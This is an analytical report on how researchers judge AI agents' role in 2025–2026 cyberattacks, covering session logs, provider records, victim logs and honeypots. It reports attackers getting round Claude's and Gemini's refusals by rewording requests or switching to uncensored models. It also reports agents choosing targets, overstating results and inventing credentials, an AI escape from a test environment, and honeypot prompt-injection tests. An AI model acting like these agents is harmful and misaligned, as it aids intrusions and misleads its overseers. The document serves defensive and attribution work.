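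AI text in a tool is thus evidence of how somebody wrote the tool, but not of who ran it. An agent may run a script that a person wrote ten years ago. The absence of such text is even less informative, because the operator can edit it out and a model that only gives advice leaves nothing in the code.

### One operator or several

The published facts about the three cases overlap less than their shared appearance in one analysis might suggest.

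| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity in 2026 | Mainly a short period in October | 24 days in August and September | January to October |
| Reported scale | At least 19 organizations tested | More than one intrusion | At least six campaigns |
| Reported targets | Organizations in Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong | A GIS server, AI workflow platforms, inference services | Edge devices and WebLogic servers |
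| Signs of AI | An agent platform and its reports | Planning and tools | Tools and scripts |
| Thefts listed in the press | None | Land and commercial records, credentials, email data | None |

All three operators left their servers exposed, attacked organizations in Japan and exploited familiar kinds of weakness. All three also used Chinese, according to TECH+. But The Hacker News reported that TrendAI researchers had no evidence at that stage that the same operator was behind the three incidents.

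The Chinese-language traces are too general to change this, because a very large number of people write Chinese and the text could have come from several places. An operator's own notes in Chinese would be good evidence that the operator reads the language. Chinese text inside a downloaded tool would be poor evidence, particularly in Case A, since CyberStrikeAI's developer works in China but its users may not. Chinese comments written by a language model would fall in between, because models usually answer in the language of the request, but the person who used the script may not have made the request.

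Similar use of AI is also weak evidence of a link between attacks. Trend Micro's *バイブハッキング* describes two campaigns against government bodies and financial institutions in Latin America in which AI agents carried out the stages from first access to data theft. The attackers in both campaigns used agents in similar ways, followed similar strategies, and set up communication tunnels between their own servers and their victims'. Trend Micro still attributed the campaigns to separate groups, and took the resemblance as a sign that such techniques had spread widely among attackers. Cases A, B and C resemble each other much less than these campaigns do, so their similarities are very weak evidence of a link.

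The similarities between UAT-10147 and Case B make it easy to add the group to the family, but they don't connect it to the case, because each is true of many attackers or many targets. Talos describes the group as Chinese-speaking. It used AI, concentrated on the Asia-Pacific region and left its server exposed. It also tried to exploit ArcGIS, a widely used GIS product, on a Vietnamese government server, and the theft in Case B took place on a GIS server.

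The dates leave both possibilities open. The campaign in Case B lasted 24 days and fell in both August and September, so it must have ended by 23 September, at least a week before the burst of activity in Case A. One person could have run both, one after the other. The operator in Case C was active throughout, so if that person also ran either of the others, they would have been running two operations at once for part of the time. This is possible, but the published facts give no reason to assume it.

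Case C, in which only the tools involved AI, continued into October, so the newer way of working had not replaced the older one. The order of the cases therefore does not show a single attacker handing more and more of the work to AI.

Convincing evidence of a link would be something that separate operators are unlikely to share by chance, such as the same private key on two servers, the same unpublished tool, or a password that one operator stole and another used. Researchers who hold copies of all three servers can search for such matches. TrendAI said there is no evidence "at this stage", so a link may still be found.

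## Session logs and model providers' records

The press accounts of the Japanese cases describe reports, tools and scripts. An AI agent, a person or both together could have produced any of them. For several other attacks, researchers have a record of the conversation between the attacker and the model.

A session log records what a user asked a model, what the model answered and which commands it ran. Cisco Talos, which collected many attackers' logs, explains that session logs stay on computers that run AI coding tools such as Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI. If a model provider keeps its own copy of the requests, that copy covers only requests sent to its models.

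These records are useful mainly because, like the conversations that CyberStrikeAI stores, they keep events in order. An investigator can see what the model had read and what the human had last told it before each command. If the human's last message was a general request to get into the system, sent an hour earlier, the investigator could work out who set the goal, who chose the step and whether anyone approved it.

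Researchers can also count the actions recorded in logs. In two long sessions from a Chinese-speaking operator, Talos counted more than 4,200 actions that the AI took with its tools, most of them commands. The operator usually supplied a goal, some credentials or an occasional hint. Another researcher with the same logs should get about the same number, which isn't true of every figure security firms have taken from such records.

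### Patriot Bait: a month of one attacker's logs

TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published in July 2026, is based on about 200 Gemini CLI session logs from 19 March to 21 April that belonged to a Russian speaker known as bandcampro. The Japanese version, *侵害までわずか6分*, names five authors, including Joseph C. Chen. Chen was among the researchers who graded the Japanese cases in October, so at least one of them had already worked with session logs.

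TrendAI had the logs because the attacker made a mistake. His infrastructure exposed everything he worked with, according to *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, TrendAI's earlier study of him. Posing as an American patriot, he ran a Telegram channel and used it for cryptocurrency fraud, so TrendAI called the campaign Patriot Bait. He also controlled eight computers in a dental clinic.

He controlled those computers through Gemini, asking in everyday Russian which machines were online or what files one of them held, and Gemini sent the commands. TrendAI found that he never typed a command into the control program himself. An investigator who saw only the commands might have thought he was a skilled operator.

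#### The 11%

The summary at the top of the July study credits bandcampro with "just 11% of the work". The conclusion makes a narrower claim, that he contributed 11% of the text over the month and the AI contributed 89%. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) used the narrower claim, the only one with a stated unit.

The amount of text is a poor measure of work. Bandcampro needed only a few words to get Gemini to start moving his whole control system to a new server, and Gemini must have written pages to do it. A model that writes longer replies would also raise the AI's share of the text without doing any more work.

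The study does not explain how TrendAI measured the text, and its figures are inconsistent. A split of 89 to 11 means the AI wrote about eight times as much as Bandcampro, but the same sentence puts the AI's output at "twelve times the actor's word count", which would leave him with less than 8% of the text. TrendAI may have used two different units. Computers usually store a Russian letter as two bytes and an English letter as one. Bandcampro wrote in Russian and Gemini mostly answered in English, so his share would be larger in bytes than in words.

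It is also unclear whether the text included program code, the output of commands, or material he pasted in. He once pasted 40 access keys for Gemini to test. If pasted material was counted, this would have increased his share of the text with almost no effort.

TrendAI credited the AI with 80% of the architectural design, all of the coding and command execution, and 90% of the diagnosis and debugging. Someone with the logs could check the coding figure by looking for code that bandcampro wrote. The design figure is harder to check, because someone has to decide what counts as one piece of design and who thought of it. TrendAI's study doesn't say who sorted the material or what rules they used, and the round numbers look like estimates. The method would be sounder if two people sorted the same sample separately and published how often they agreed.

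#### The six minutes

The study's title refers to the time Gemini took to move the command-and-control system. TrendAI published a timeline, in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:42 | Bandcampro tells Gemini to study the migration. |
| 12:48 | The new servers are running. |
| 14:20 | He returns from a break, and Gemini reports that no victim's computer has connected. |
| 15:12 | Gemini identifies the cause and tells him to shut down the old server. |
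| 15:22 | He shuts it down, and Gemini confirms that all the computers have reconnected. |

It took six minutes to get the servers running, but the system did not control any computers until two hours and 40 minutes after the first instruction. Neither figure includes preparation, since Gemini was following an existing migration guide. This is still fast for one man with little technical skill, but it is not an example of a six-minute recovery that defenders could base their plans on.

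The 92-minute break is better evidence about autonomy than the six minutes. TrendAI reported that Gemini output "VICTORY!" in Russian at 12:48. The new system was useless for the next 92 minutes, and the timeline has no entry until bandcampro came back. An agent working unattended could have looked for the fault during that time. The gap is consistent with an agent that had reported its task complete and was waiting for the next message.

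TrendAI's two studies also describe the repair a little differently. In the earlier one, bandcampro and Gemini "debugged together" after 12:48. In the later one, Gemini diagnosed the problem and bandcampro switched off the old server when told to. Both are reasonable readings of the same log, but crediting the AI with 90% of the debugging requires first deciding whether switching off a server counts as debugging.

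#### The 59 suggestions

TrendAI counted 59 unprompted suggestions or improvements from Gemini during the migration session. During the campaign, Gemini also suggested using an idle hijacked computer. Some of this probably was initiative, but chatbots often end an answer by offering to do more, and TrendAI did not explain in the study whether it counted such offers.

How often Gemini made suggestions depends on how long the session lasted. If it ran from 12:42 to 15:22, Gemini made its 59 suggestions at a rate of about one every three minutes. The earlier study treats the migration as one phase of a 16-hour session, which would make the rate fewer than four an hour. TrendAI did not publish the most useful figures, which would be how many of the 59 suggestions bandcampro accepted or how many Gemini acted on without waiting for him.

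#### Failures and gaps in the logs

The logs record failures that would be hard to find in an attacker's finished tools. When bandcampro asked for a program that would spread itself through a network, Gemini refused. TrendAI found that when bandcampro couldn't get around a refusal, he asked for something else. In another session, Gemini found a way towards one company's internal systems, but the session grew so long that the model lost track of the work. These episodes show how much the operation depended on the model, and that bandcampro decided what to try next.

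Even these logs cover only part of his activity. He used a separate service, Venice.ai, for a chatbot aimed at his followers. Gemini also sometimes declined a task and then suggested how he could do it by hand. Any work he did that way would be missing from percentages based on the logs.

Google's records might be harder to interpret than the attacker's session logs. According to TrendAI, he rotated through 73 Gemini access keys, which were probably stolen. Each key identifies a customer. If he used them for these sessions, his requests would have appeared in Google's records as traffic from dozens of unrelated customers, and Google would have had to connect them to recognize a single campaign.

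### Two Latin American campaigns with different evidence

Trend Micro attributed the two Latin American campaigns to separate groups. TrendAI's *Vibe Hacking*, the English version of that study from May 2026, calls them SHADOW-AETHER-040 and SHADOW-AETHER-064. The researchers had conversations from the first but only scripts and other tools from the second, so comparing the two is a good test of what conversations add to the evidence.

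SHADOW-AETHER-040 misconfigured a command-and-control server, and TrendAI found the attacker's conversations with an AI agent there. The agent was a command-line tool that sent the attacker's requests to Anthropic's Claude and ran commands based on the replies. The conversations are direct evidence that the model's answers led to actions on victims' systems.

TrendAI wrote that the group "didn't fully delegate operations to the AI agent". The same conversations show that the attackers watched the agent, and interrupted and corrected it when it went off course. Claude frequently refused when a request named a government body as the target, and the attackers then had to keep rephrasing the request as an authorized security test until it complied.

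They also made the agent keep notes on each victim in a separate folder so that it could resume unfinished work later. These notes must have looked rather like the 19 reports in Case A, but in this case a human was closely steering the agent while it wrote the notes.

For SHADOW-AETHER-064, which attacked financial organizations in Brazil, the main evidence was text inside attack scripts, some of which described reasoning and decisions. TrendAI concluded that an agent had generated these scripts while working, to complete smaller tasks. That is probably right, because people rarely write out their reasoning in a script they mean to use once. But the text can't show whether a person read each script before it ran, and TrendAI could not identify the model.

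TrendAI's researchers read the first group's instructions to its agent but inferred the second group's. The tables listing the tasks each group delegated, 16 for the first and 11 for the second, have the same layout and do not show this difference in evidence.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had similar evidence when it studied a Brazilian campaign that used one of the same tools as SHADOW-AETHER-064. The attackers tried to install nine numbered versions of the tool within two hours. They also had attack scripts with words like "creative" and "careful" in their names. Unit 42 took both as signs that a language model was producing the files. The numbered versions are weak evidence, because programmers have always numbered their versions and the attackers may have written these before they started trying to install them. The adjectives are more suggestive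 because they look like labels for several attempts at one request, though a record of the request would be much better evidence.

### The breach of Mexican government systems

SHADOW-AETHER-040 is the group behind a breach of Mexican government systems that became public in February 2026. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported the Israeli startup Gambit Security's finding that an unknown person had written to Claude in Spanish, told it to act as an elite hacker, and used it to find weaknesses and write attack scripts. TrendAI noticed that these details matched its own case. It confirmed the match when a fuller report supplied indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other investigators can search for.

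The victim counts differ but are compatible, because Gambit's covers a longer period. TrendAI's conversations showed break-ins at six government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) gave Gambit's total as at least nine public organizations and 195 million records, in a campaign that lasted until mid-February.

#### Assistant or executor

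Several firms that examined material from this attack described Claude's part in it differently. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), based on files and Spanish-language logs from the attacker's server, called Claude "a supporting tool". TrendAI described it as mainly an assistant. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* called it the "primary technical executor". Expert Insights reported that Gambit found a mix of manual techniques and AI-assisted automation.

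These labels conflict less than they seem to, because "executor" describes who wrote the tools and carried out the technical steps, and "assistant" describes who was in charge. An attacker can give all the orders and do hardly any of the technical work. The firms also studied different material. Dragos, which specializes in industrial systems, examined more than 350 artefacts, mostly AI-generated scripts, and concentrated on one victim, a water utility in the Monterrey area.

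The water utility provides the best evidence in the case that a model influenced the direction of the attack. The attacker had asked Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that connected this network to industrial equipment, identified it as such, and rated it an important target. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had been looking for industrial systems or knew much about them. Claude then researched how to get in and tried many passwords, all of which failed.

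The human chose the victim and the general task, and the model chose the water system as a target. This was a real degree of autonomy, which a list of the commands would not have revealed. An investigator who saw only the password guesses would probably have assumed that the attacker had meant to reach the water system from the start.

#### Claims of success and claims of refusal

A conversation log is less reliable evidence of an attack's results. It can include a model's output saying that a theft succeeded, but that output may be wrong. SC Media reported that Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Stolen files are better evidence, and Oasis found about 150 gigabytes of data from the campaign, including birth, marriage and death records. Oasis was more cautious about the tax authority, describing some files only as potentially related to a tax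 system.

The providers' statements are a second, though limited, source of evidence. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Anthropic had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This supports Gambit's basic account, because Anthropic could compare the claims with its own data.

OpenAI's account is harder to reconcile with the researchers' findings. The company told Bloomberg that its tools had refused the attacker's requests and that it had banned the accounts. But Dragos found that the attacker used OpenAI's GPT models to process collected data and write up the results in Spanish. Both could be true if the models refused openly hostile requests but accepted ones that looked like ordinary data analysis, or if the attacker had accounts that OpenAI had not found. Counts of the requests the models answered and refused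 would help settle this.

### GTG-1002: a provider's own estimate

Anthropic relied on its own records in the espionage case that Trend Micro later cited to promote AI-driven defences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few. The group's system, built around Claude Code, divided attacks into small technical tasks and assigned them to several instances of Claude.

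Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out "80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently" and that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". These figures may not be shares of the same total, since effort also includes strategy.

Anthropic based its estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but its report doesn't define a unit of work. Two examples in the report give some idea of how the time was divided. In one, Claude found and exploited a weakness in one to four hours, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the human spent five to 20 minutes. Measured by time alone, the human share in these examples is between about 1% and 14%. Anthropic's figure for the humans is higher, so it must have included something else or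 come from other parts of the operation.

#### Where the humans decided

The human operators chose the targets. Anthropic also described three later points at which they had to give approval:

- moving from reconnaissance to active exploitation
- using stolen credentials to go further into a network
- deciding which data to take and keep

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Anthropic's estimate of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign.

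This describes autonomy more usefully than the percentage does. It shows that GTG-1002 was a supervised operation in which the agents worked for hours between approvals and humans made the most consequential decisions. Approving a break-in may take someone only two minutes, but the break-in would not have gone ahead without that approval.

Anthropic wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Activity peaked at thousands of requests, with several operations a second. Nobody can read and approve steps at that speed, so the argument is sound for the peaks. The peak tempo is weak evidence about the rest of the campaign, since 3,000 requests at three a second would take less than 17 minutes.

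The speed also doesn't show how much the model decided. According to Anthropic, the attackers' own software kept track of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. Some of what looks like AI autonomy may therefore have been ordinary programming in that software. A provider sees the requests such software sends, but not necessarily the rules that determine them.

#### The model's errors

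Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic wrote that the attackers had to carefully check every result Claude claimed, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. The results needed validation, and if people did the checking, they may well have done it outside Claude, by trying a password themselves or reading a stolen file. The estimate would then leave out the hours that the attackers spent on checking, and the real human share of the effort could be higher than 20%.

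The errors also affect how far outsiders can trust this kind of record. Claude documented the operation as it worked, and its confident progress reports could make an attack look more successful than it was. Anthropic seems to have known this, because it counted only the intrusions it had validated.

### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

The report drew immediate criticism. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", and the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. CyberScoop reported that Beaumont also criticized the report for a lack of transparency. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do "what nobody else can do".

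An operation like GTG-1002 is no longer hard to believe. In 2026, as Cisco Talos recounts, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, combined several real weaknesses and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some critics had earlier doubted that AI could do what Anthropic described. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a summary of the objections, reported that researchers had found agents unable to carry out multi-step tasks without human input.

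The complaint about evidence has held up better. The fact that an attack was possible doesn't show that this one was 80 to 90 percent autonomous, and readers still have only Anthropic's word for that figure. Anthropic also has mixed motives. Spies' use of its product is embarrassing, but the report also lets the company advertise how capable the product is and argue that defenders need the same abilities.

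In the Mexican case, TrendAI used indicators of compromise to confirm that two sets of researchers were describing the same group. If Anthropic had published indicators for GTG-1002, other firms could have looked for the attack in their own data and checked that it took place. But the indicators would not have shown whether a person or Claude chose the commands. To show that, Anthropic would have had to publish edited transcripts, or at least a count of the steps Claude took between human messages.

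Anthropic's report partly answers its critics. The company wrote that it had notified the authorities and industry partners, and had shared information with affected organizations where appropriate, so some people outside Anthropic may have seen more evidence. Publishing everything could also have helped other attackers, although that is a better reason to withhold the prompts than to withhold how a percentage was calculated.

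### What never reaches a log

Session logs contain what a person told the model, which may not be what the person thought. Bandcampro, the operators of GTG-1002 and the attacker in Mexico all presented their attacks as legitimate security work. A log also can't show why an attacker picked a target or what they discussed with a partner on the phone. If a person waits 20 minutes and then types "yes", they may have spent that time studying the model's plan or doing something unrelated.

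Cisco Talos recovered no conversations in its study of one operator, probably a French speaker, who collected stolen credentials on a large scale. It did find the operator's standing instructions to the AI and a list of 121 kinds of command that the AI could run without asking. These files show that the operator wanted the agent to work with few interruptions, but not how often the operator stepped in anyway.

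Some of the conversations that Talos did recover did not show the crime. A Turkish-speaking operator mined cryptocurrency on hijacked computers and ran AI throughout their own servers. In the recovered conversations, the AI repaired logins and managed services, but nothing connected it with the mining tools. An analyst who saw AI throughout those servers could easily have called the mining AI-driven. In another case, the logs showed that a model had written a series of marketing emails for a bulk mailer, but not that anyone had sent them.

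Refusals can be especially misleading in a provider's records. When a model refused to help a Spanish-speaking attacker find weaknesses in apps on Telegram, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which cooperated. The attacker later put the agent into an autonomous mode, and in at least one case the agent copied an app's database, with details of more than 1,300 users. The first provider's record would have ended with the refusal, making its safeguards appear to have worked.

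Nobody has named the models used in the Japanese cases, so the attackers may have run them on their own machines. If so, no provider has a record of the sessions, and the only logs are those the attackers can choose to keep or delete.

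## Victims' logs, honeypots and internet scans

A website's owner also has a record of an attack, and the attacker can't edit it without breaking in first. A web server normally logs each request's time, the sender's internet address, the page requested, and the status code and size of the response. An investigator can use this log to work out how fast the requests came, how much of the site they covered, how often they repeated, and whether they changed after an error.

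A company that finds 500 strange requests has to infer from their pattern whether a person, a script or a language model chose them.

### What speed and pattern can show

High speed is a poor sign of AI, although people often treat it as one. It can rule out a person typing every request by hand, but an ordinary scanner can send hundreds of requests a second because it only has to work through a list. A language model has to process a response and generate its next step, which often takes several seconds. Traffic at hundreds of requests a second is therefore evidence against a model having chosen each request, but an AI agent may still have started the scanner. Slow traffic isn't clear evidence of AI either, because attackers can slow their scanners down to avoid setting off alarms.

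The breadth and repetition of requests are more useful for recognizing scripts. A simple scanner requests the same pages in the same order from every site, including pages for software the site doesn't run. A sender that requests only pages that exist has probably looked at the site first, as an AI agent or a patient person would.

Adaptation is the most informative of these features. When a site returns an oddly worded error and the next request makes sense only if the sender understood it, a simple script probably didn't send that request, but a person could have. Analysts who infer AI from a log therefore tend to look for traffic that is both too heavy for a person and too flexible for a script.

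### 326 addresses in 40 minutes

The Japanese web security firm Cyber Security Cloud made this combined argument on 9 October, in *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性* (2026). It searched its own traffic records for two internet addresses that another security company, Macnica, had published in connection with the recent leaks. The search led to requests sent from 326 addresses in about 40 minutes, which the firm attributed to one attacker because they shared an identifier. It found several attacks of this kind, each with more than 1,200 requests in about 40 minutes.

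That is about one request every two seconds and fewer than four per address. A firewall that counts requests from each address would probably miss them. Ordinary software can switch addresses automatically, so the switching is not evidence of AI. Cyber Security Cloud considered the volume too high for manual work, but a person using a tool to send small batches of test requests could reach it, and a scanner can produce far more.

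The firm's better evidence is the order of events on one site. The attacker first tried to get past the login page with SQL injection (entering database commands into a form). When that failed, they logged in with an ordinary account and tried again on the pages behind the login. When that failed too, they looked for a way to take other customers' loyalty points, then left. The attacker also used different tools on different sites.

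Cyber Security Cloud thought this behaviour came from something that judged each response before choosing the next step, possibly an AI agent. The firm also believed the attacker had created the ordinary user account in advance, which weakens the inference a little, because logging in was probably part of the plan before the first attempt failed. A short script or a tester's checklist could also set out a few steps, each to be tried if the one before it fails. It would be harder to explain changes within a step that way, such as a new attempt that responds to the exact error the site had just returned, but the published description covers such behaviour only in general terms.

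The firm saw no sign that the same addresses had attacked several sites at once. This is consistent with one person moving from site to site, but also with an agent platform working through a queue, as CyberStrikeAI does.

Cyber Security Cloud acknowledged that it had inferred the use of AI from the attacker's behaviour, and that neither it nor Macnica had found any direct trace of AI. Cyber Security Cloud's records were incomplete, especially for 18 to 28 September. It found that the attacker did not return to the same site on another day, but a second visit could have fallen in a gap in the records.

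### One incident and a whole season

Some experts were confident that AI had played a part in the attacks as a whole, but not in any particular one. On 8 October, ITmedia NEWS (2026), in *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か*, reported an expert view that outsiders could not establish whether AI had been involved in an individual incident. It also reported that, given the features of the attacks, it was more natural to think that AI was involved than that it was not. In a post on Macnica's research blog, specialists from three companies also found the misuse of AI hard to deny, according to ITmedia AI+'s *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」* (2026).

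These positions are compatible. If only one attacker in ten used AI, any particular incident would probably not involve it, but there would still be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 unrelated incidents did. The experts may well have believed that the true share was much higher. But it is easy to be nearly certain that AI played some part in a run of attacks, particularly if "using AI" includes asking a chatbot to write a script.

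### From GMO's logs to a server with ARTEX

On 14 October, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae wrote that AI had probably carried out the attacks it was investigating. It based this judgment on forensic logs, the records investigators collect from victims' computers after a break-in. The firm later reported on the attackers' side as well, and wrote that its discovery of ARTEX, announced on 19 October, supported the judgment.

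The discovery of ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing system, on the attacker's own server supports GMO's estimate, because it makes it very unlikely that the attacker had no AI system at all. GMO published the estimate before the discovery, so it did not simply reread the logs after learning about ARTEX, although it may already have been examining the server.

But the discovery doesn't show that ARTEX sent the requests in those logs. An attacker who keeps ARTEX on a server can still use other tools for some attacks. The best evidence that ARTEX sent a request would be a match between the victim's log and an action ARTEX recorded against the same site at the same second. GMO may have found such matches, but its post doesn't describe any.

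One correct estimate is also weak evidence that the method is reliable. As with the detection of AI-written code, a test would need to measure how often logs that looked AI-driven led to a server without AI, and how often logs that looked human led to a server like this one.

#### Seven servers and eight leaks

The server with ARTEX had targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same industry. As far as GMO could observe, almost all the server's targets were in Japan. GMO used this pattern to look for similar infrastructure and found six more servers whose operators used AI and mainly attacked Japanese companies. Each server had its own range of target industries, such as insurance and finance for one and education, gifts and printing for another.

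GMO did not name the AI tools on the six servers, so the servers may not have run ARTEX. The targets were concentrated in particular industries, which suggests that somebody chose them deliberately, perhaps by giving an agent a list. The resemblance between the servers is weaker evidence than it looks, because GMO searched for servers that matched the one it already had.

Eight of the companies that GMO identified as targets had announced leaks in September or October. GMO concluded that a single group had caused several of the leaks, but EconoTimes noted that GMO did not tie each one to a specific system. Eight matches are unlikely to be pure coincidence, since only a few dozen Japanese organizations a month disclose any security incident. Still, a site weak enough to attract one attacker may attract others, so the attacker on GMO's server may not have been the one who took the data.

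The published findings are also narrower than the headline of GMO's post, which attributed many of the recent intrusions to AI. According to Cyber Security Cloud, Macnica had counted 119 disclosures in 2026, up to 6 October, of personal data leaks from Japanese companies' web systems. That count covers a longer period than GMO's count of eight companies, so the two can't be used to calculate AI's share. But GMO would need to connect many more leaks to servers like these to support its headline.

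EconoTimes described a separate GMO advisory of 15 October about attackers who rotated through hundreds of addresses to get around firewall limits. The tactic resembles what Cyber Security Cloud saw, but GMO did not link it to the servers that ran ARTEX.

### ARTEX in South Korea

CrowdStrike, an American security firm, had already found ARTEX in a campaign against South Korean banks. According to the summary of CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), the attacker took data. Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) described how the researchers traced the attacks, which ran from late September to early October.

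The researchers linked all the attacks to one internet address, where they found ARTEX and an open folder. A document in the folder contained instructions in Chinese for an AI model on how to carry out penetration tests. It also contained a second address, in Hong Kong. There, they found ARTEX's configuration files, saved sessions from Claude Code and the notes that Claude Code keeps from one session to the next.

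This is stronger evidence than GMO has published for Japan, because it connects the attacks to a server, the server to an AI tool, and the tool's user to saved conversations. In those conversations, Coker reported, the attacker asked the AI for help finding Telegram groups that trade in Korean data. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) added that the attacker had asked for a security researcher's résumé. A person looking for buyers for stolen data, and perhaps for a job, was evidently deciding what the operation was for.

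#### Which model did the work

Like CyberStrikeAI, ARTEX needs an outside language model, and investigators identified the main one used in the Korean case. Coker reported that it was DeepSeek v4.1-flash and that the attacker used Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for additional Claude Code sessions.

Claude Code is a program that can send requests to other companies' models, and it apparently did so in this campaign. A saved Claude Code session therefore does not prove that Anthropic's Claude model gave the answers. News accounts also said the attacker asked Claude for help, but did not make clear which sessions ran on which model.

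#### What "all of it" means

Adam Meyers, who heads the CrowdStrike team that investigated the attacks, answered "All of it" when Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, asked him what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to accomplish.

Meyers said that AI had performed tasks that used to require specialist skills, such as finding weaknesses in websites. This doesn't mean that AI chose the banks or worked without supervision. He also said that the attacks succeeded because the banks had left systems poorly protected. In several cases, the attacker got in through systems for employees or loan brokers rather than the core banking platform.

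The number of victims is uncertain. AsiaOne reported on 8 October that at least nine South Korean banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local reports. Two weeks later, Moon reported that regulators had confirmed hacks at 16 financial companies, which exposed the data of roughly 100,000 people. CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organizations were affected by the attacker it described, so 16 is not a reliable count of ARTEX's victims.

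GMO suspected that attackers were using the same methods in both countries, but CrowdStrike did not establish that the same operator was behind the attacks in both. ARTEX is poor evidence of a link, because its developer published it on GitHub, where anyone could download it.

### A thousand suspected servers

The two investigations covered a handful of servers, while the count that JPCERT/CC and its foreign partners reported in November covered about 1,000.

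Researchers usually find such servers by scanning. Several companies regularly connect to addresses across the public internet and store the responses. Investigators may be able to identify a program with a web interface by its login page title, banner text or digital certificate. If they know what ARTEX looks like, they can search the stored responses for more copies. The news report does not describe JPCERT/CC's method, but the centre identified AI tools on the servers, and some servers were open enough for investigators to see other software on them.

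A match in an internet scan shows that a tool was running, but not what anyone did with it, as with the CyberStrikeAI banner in the FortiGate campaign. A student may have installed it out of curiosity, or a company may use it to test its own website. According to AsiaOne, ARTEX's GitHub page restricts the tool to learning, code research and local technical tests. Copies on rented servers open to the whole internet don't fit that description very well, but they don't prove a crime.

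JPCERT/CC had evidence beyond the presence of the tools. A Kyodo news agency report in The Straits Times said the servers "appeared to be" searching for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files. If investigators observed this traffic, it is much better evidence of attacks than a login page. The report does not say on how many servers they observed it, and elsewhere it says only that the servers "may have used AI". One server contained traces of an Anthropic programming tool, but as the Korean case shows, such traces would not identify which model the tool was using.

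It is also hard to estimate the number of attackers from the count. GMO thought attackers were preparing a separate server for each campaign, so one group could account for many of the 1,000. If an operator moved to a new address every week, a count that ran from October to mid-November could include the same installation several times. But scans miss tools behind a firewall or on a home computer. The difference between the 1,000 servers and the 600 to 700 that JPCERT/CC was tracking is unexplained. Some servers may have gone offline, or foreign partners may have been tracking them.

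The 20 or so companies that GMO found on one server are not a reliable basis for estimating the number of targets across all 1,000 servers in the count. GMO chose that server because it was already connected with attacks, and a typical server in the count may have had far fewer targets, or none.

### Decoys that test the attacker

A company reading its logs can only study what the attacker happened to do, but researchers can also test attackers with a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract and record them. They control the decoy's responses, so they can include something that a language model would probably react to differently from a script or a person.

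Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, described an early version in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). Their decoy imitated a server that accepts remote logins. The researchers put text into its responses that a language model might follow as an instruction but a simple script would ignore. They also measured how quickly the reply came, because a person needs time to read and type.

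Using both tests helps distinguish AI agents from people, who can understand the text but usually can't answer it within a second or two, and from scripts, which can answer instantly but can't understand it. In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, and the researchers attributed eight of them to potential AI agents. By the time MIT Technology Review reported on the project in April 2025, the decoy had recorded more than 11 million attempts. The researchers still counted eight potential agents and had confirmed two of them.

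Eight detections in 8.13 million attempts is about one in a million. A test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in every million would produce about eight detections even if no agents were present. The true error rate is unknown because the researchers could not check who or what had made each attempt. Requiring a sender to pass both tests should have made false detections rare, but it could not show whether a detected agent belonged to a criminal or to a researcher curious about the experiment.

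The small number is also a poor estimate of how common agents were. Much of the traffic to this kind of decoy is automated password guessing, and one simple program can make thousands of attempts, so agents' share of attempts can differ from their share of attackers. An agent would have escaped detection if it ignored the planted text. It might also have sent all its traffic through an ordinary scanner, in which case the text would never have reached a model.

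In a laboratory test, researchers can measure how often planted text works because they know which attackers are agents. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese tested decoys meant to disrupt an attacking agent. In more than 95% of trials, the decoys disrupted agents that the researchers ran themselves. This suggests that many agents of the time would have reacted to planted instructions, but it does not show how often a detector would mistake people or scripts for agents.

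Both tests have probably become less reliable since then. Developers train newer models to resist instructions hidden in what they read, so fewer agents may react to planted text. Models that reason at length before acting can take as long as a person to reply. In 2026, a honeypot built to the 2024 design might therefore miss capable agents while still catching simple ones.

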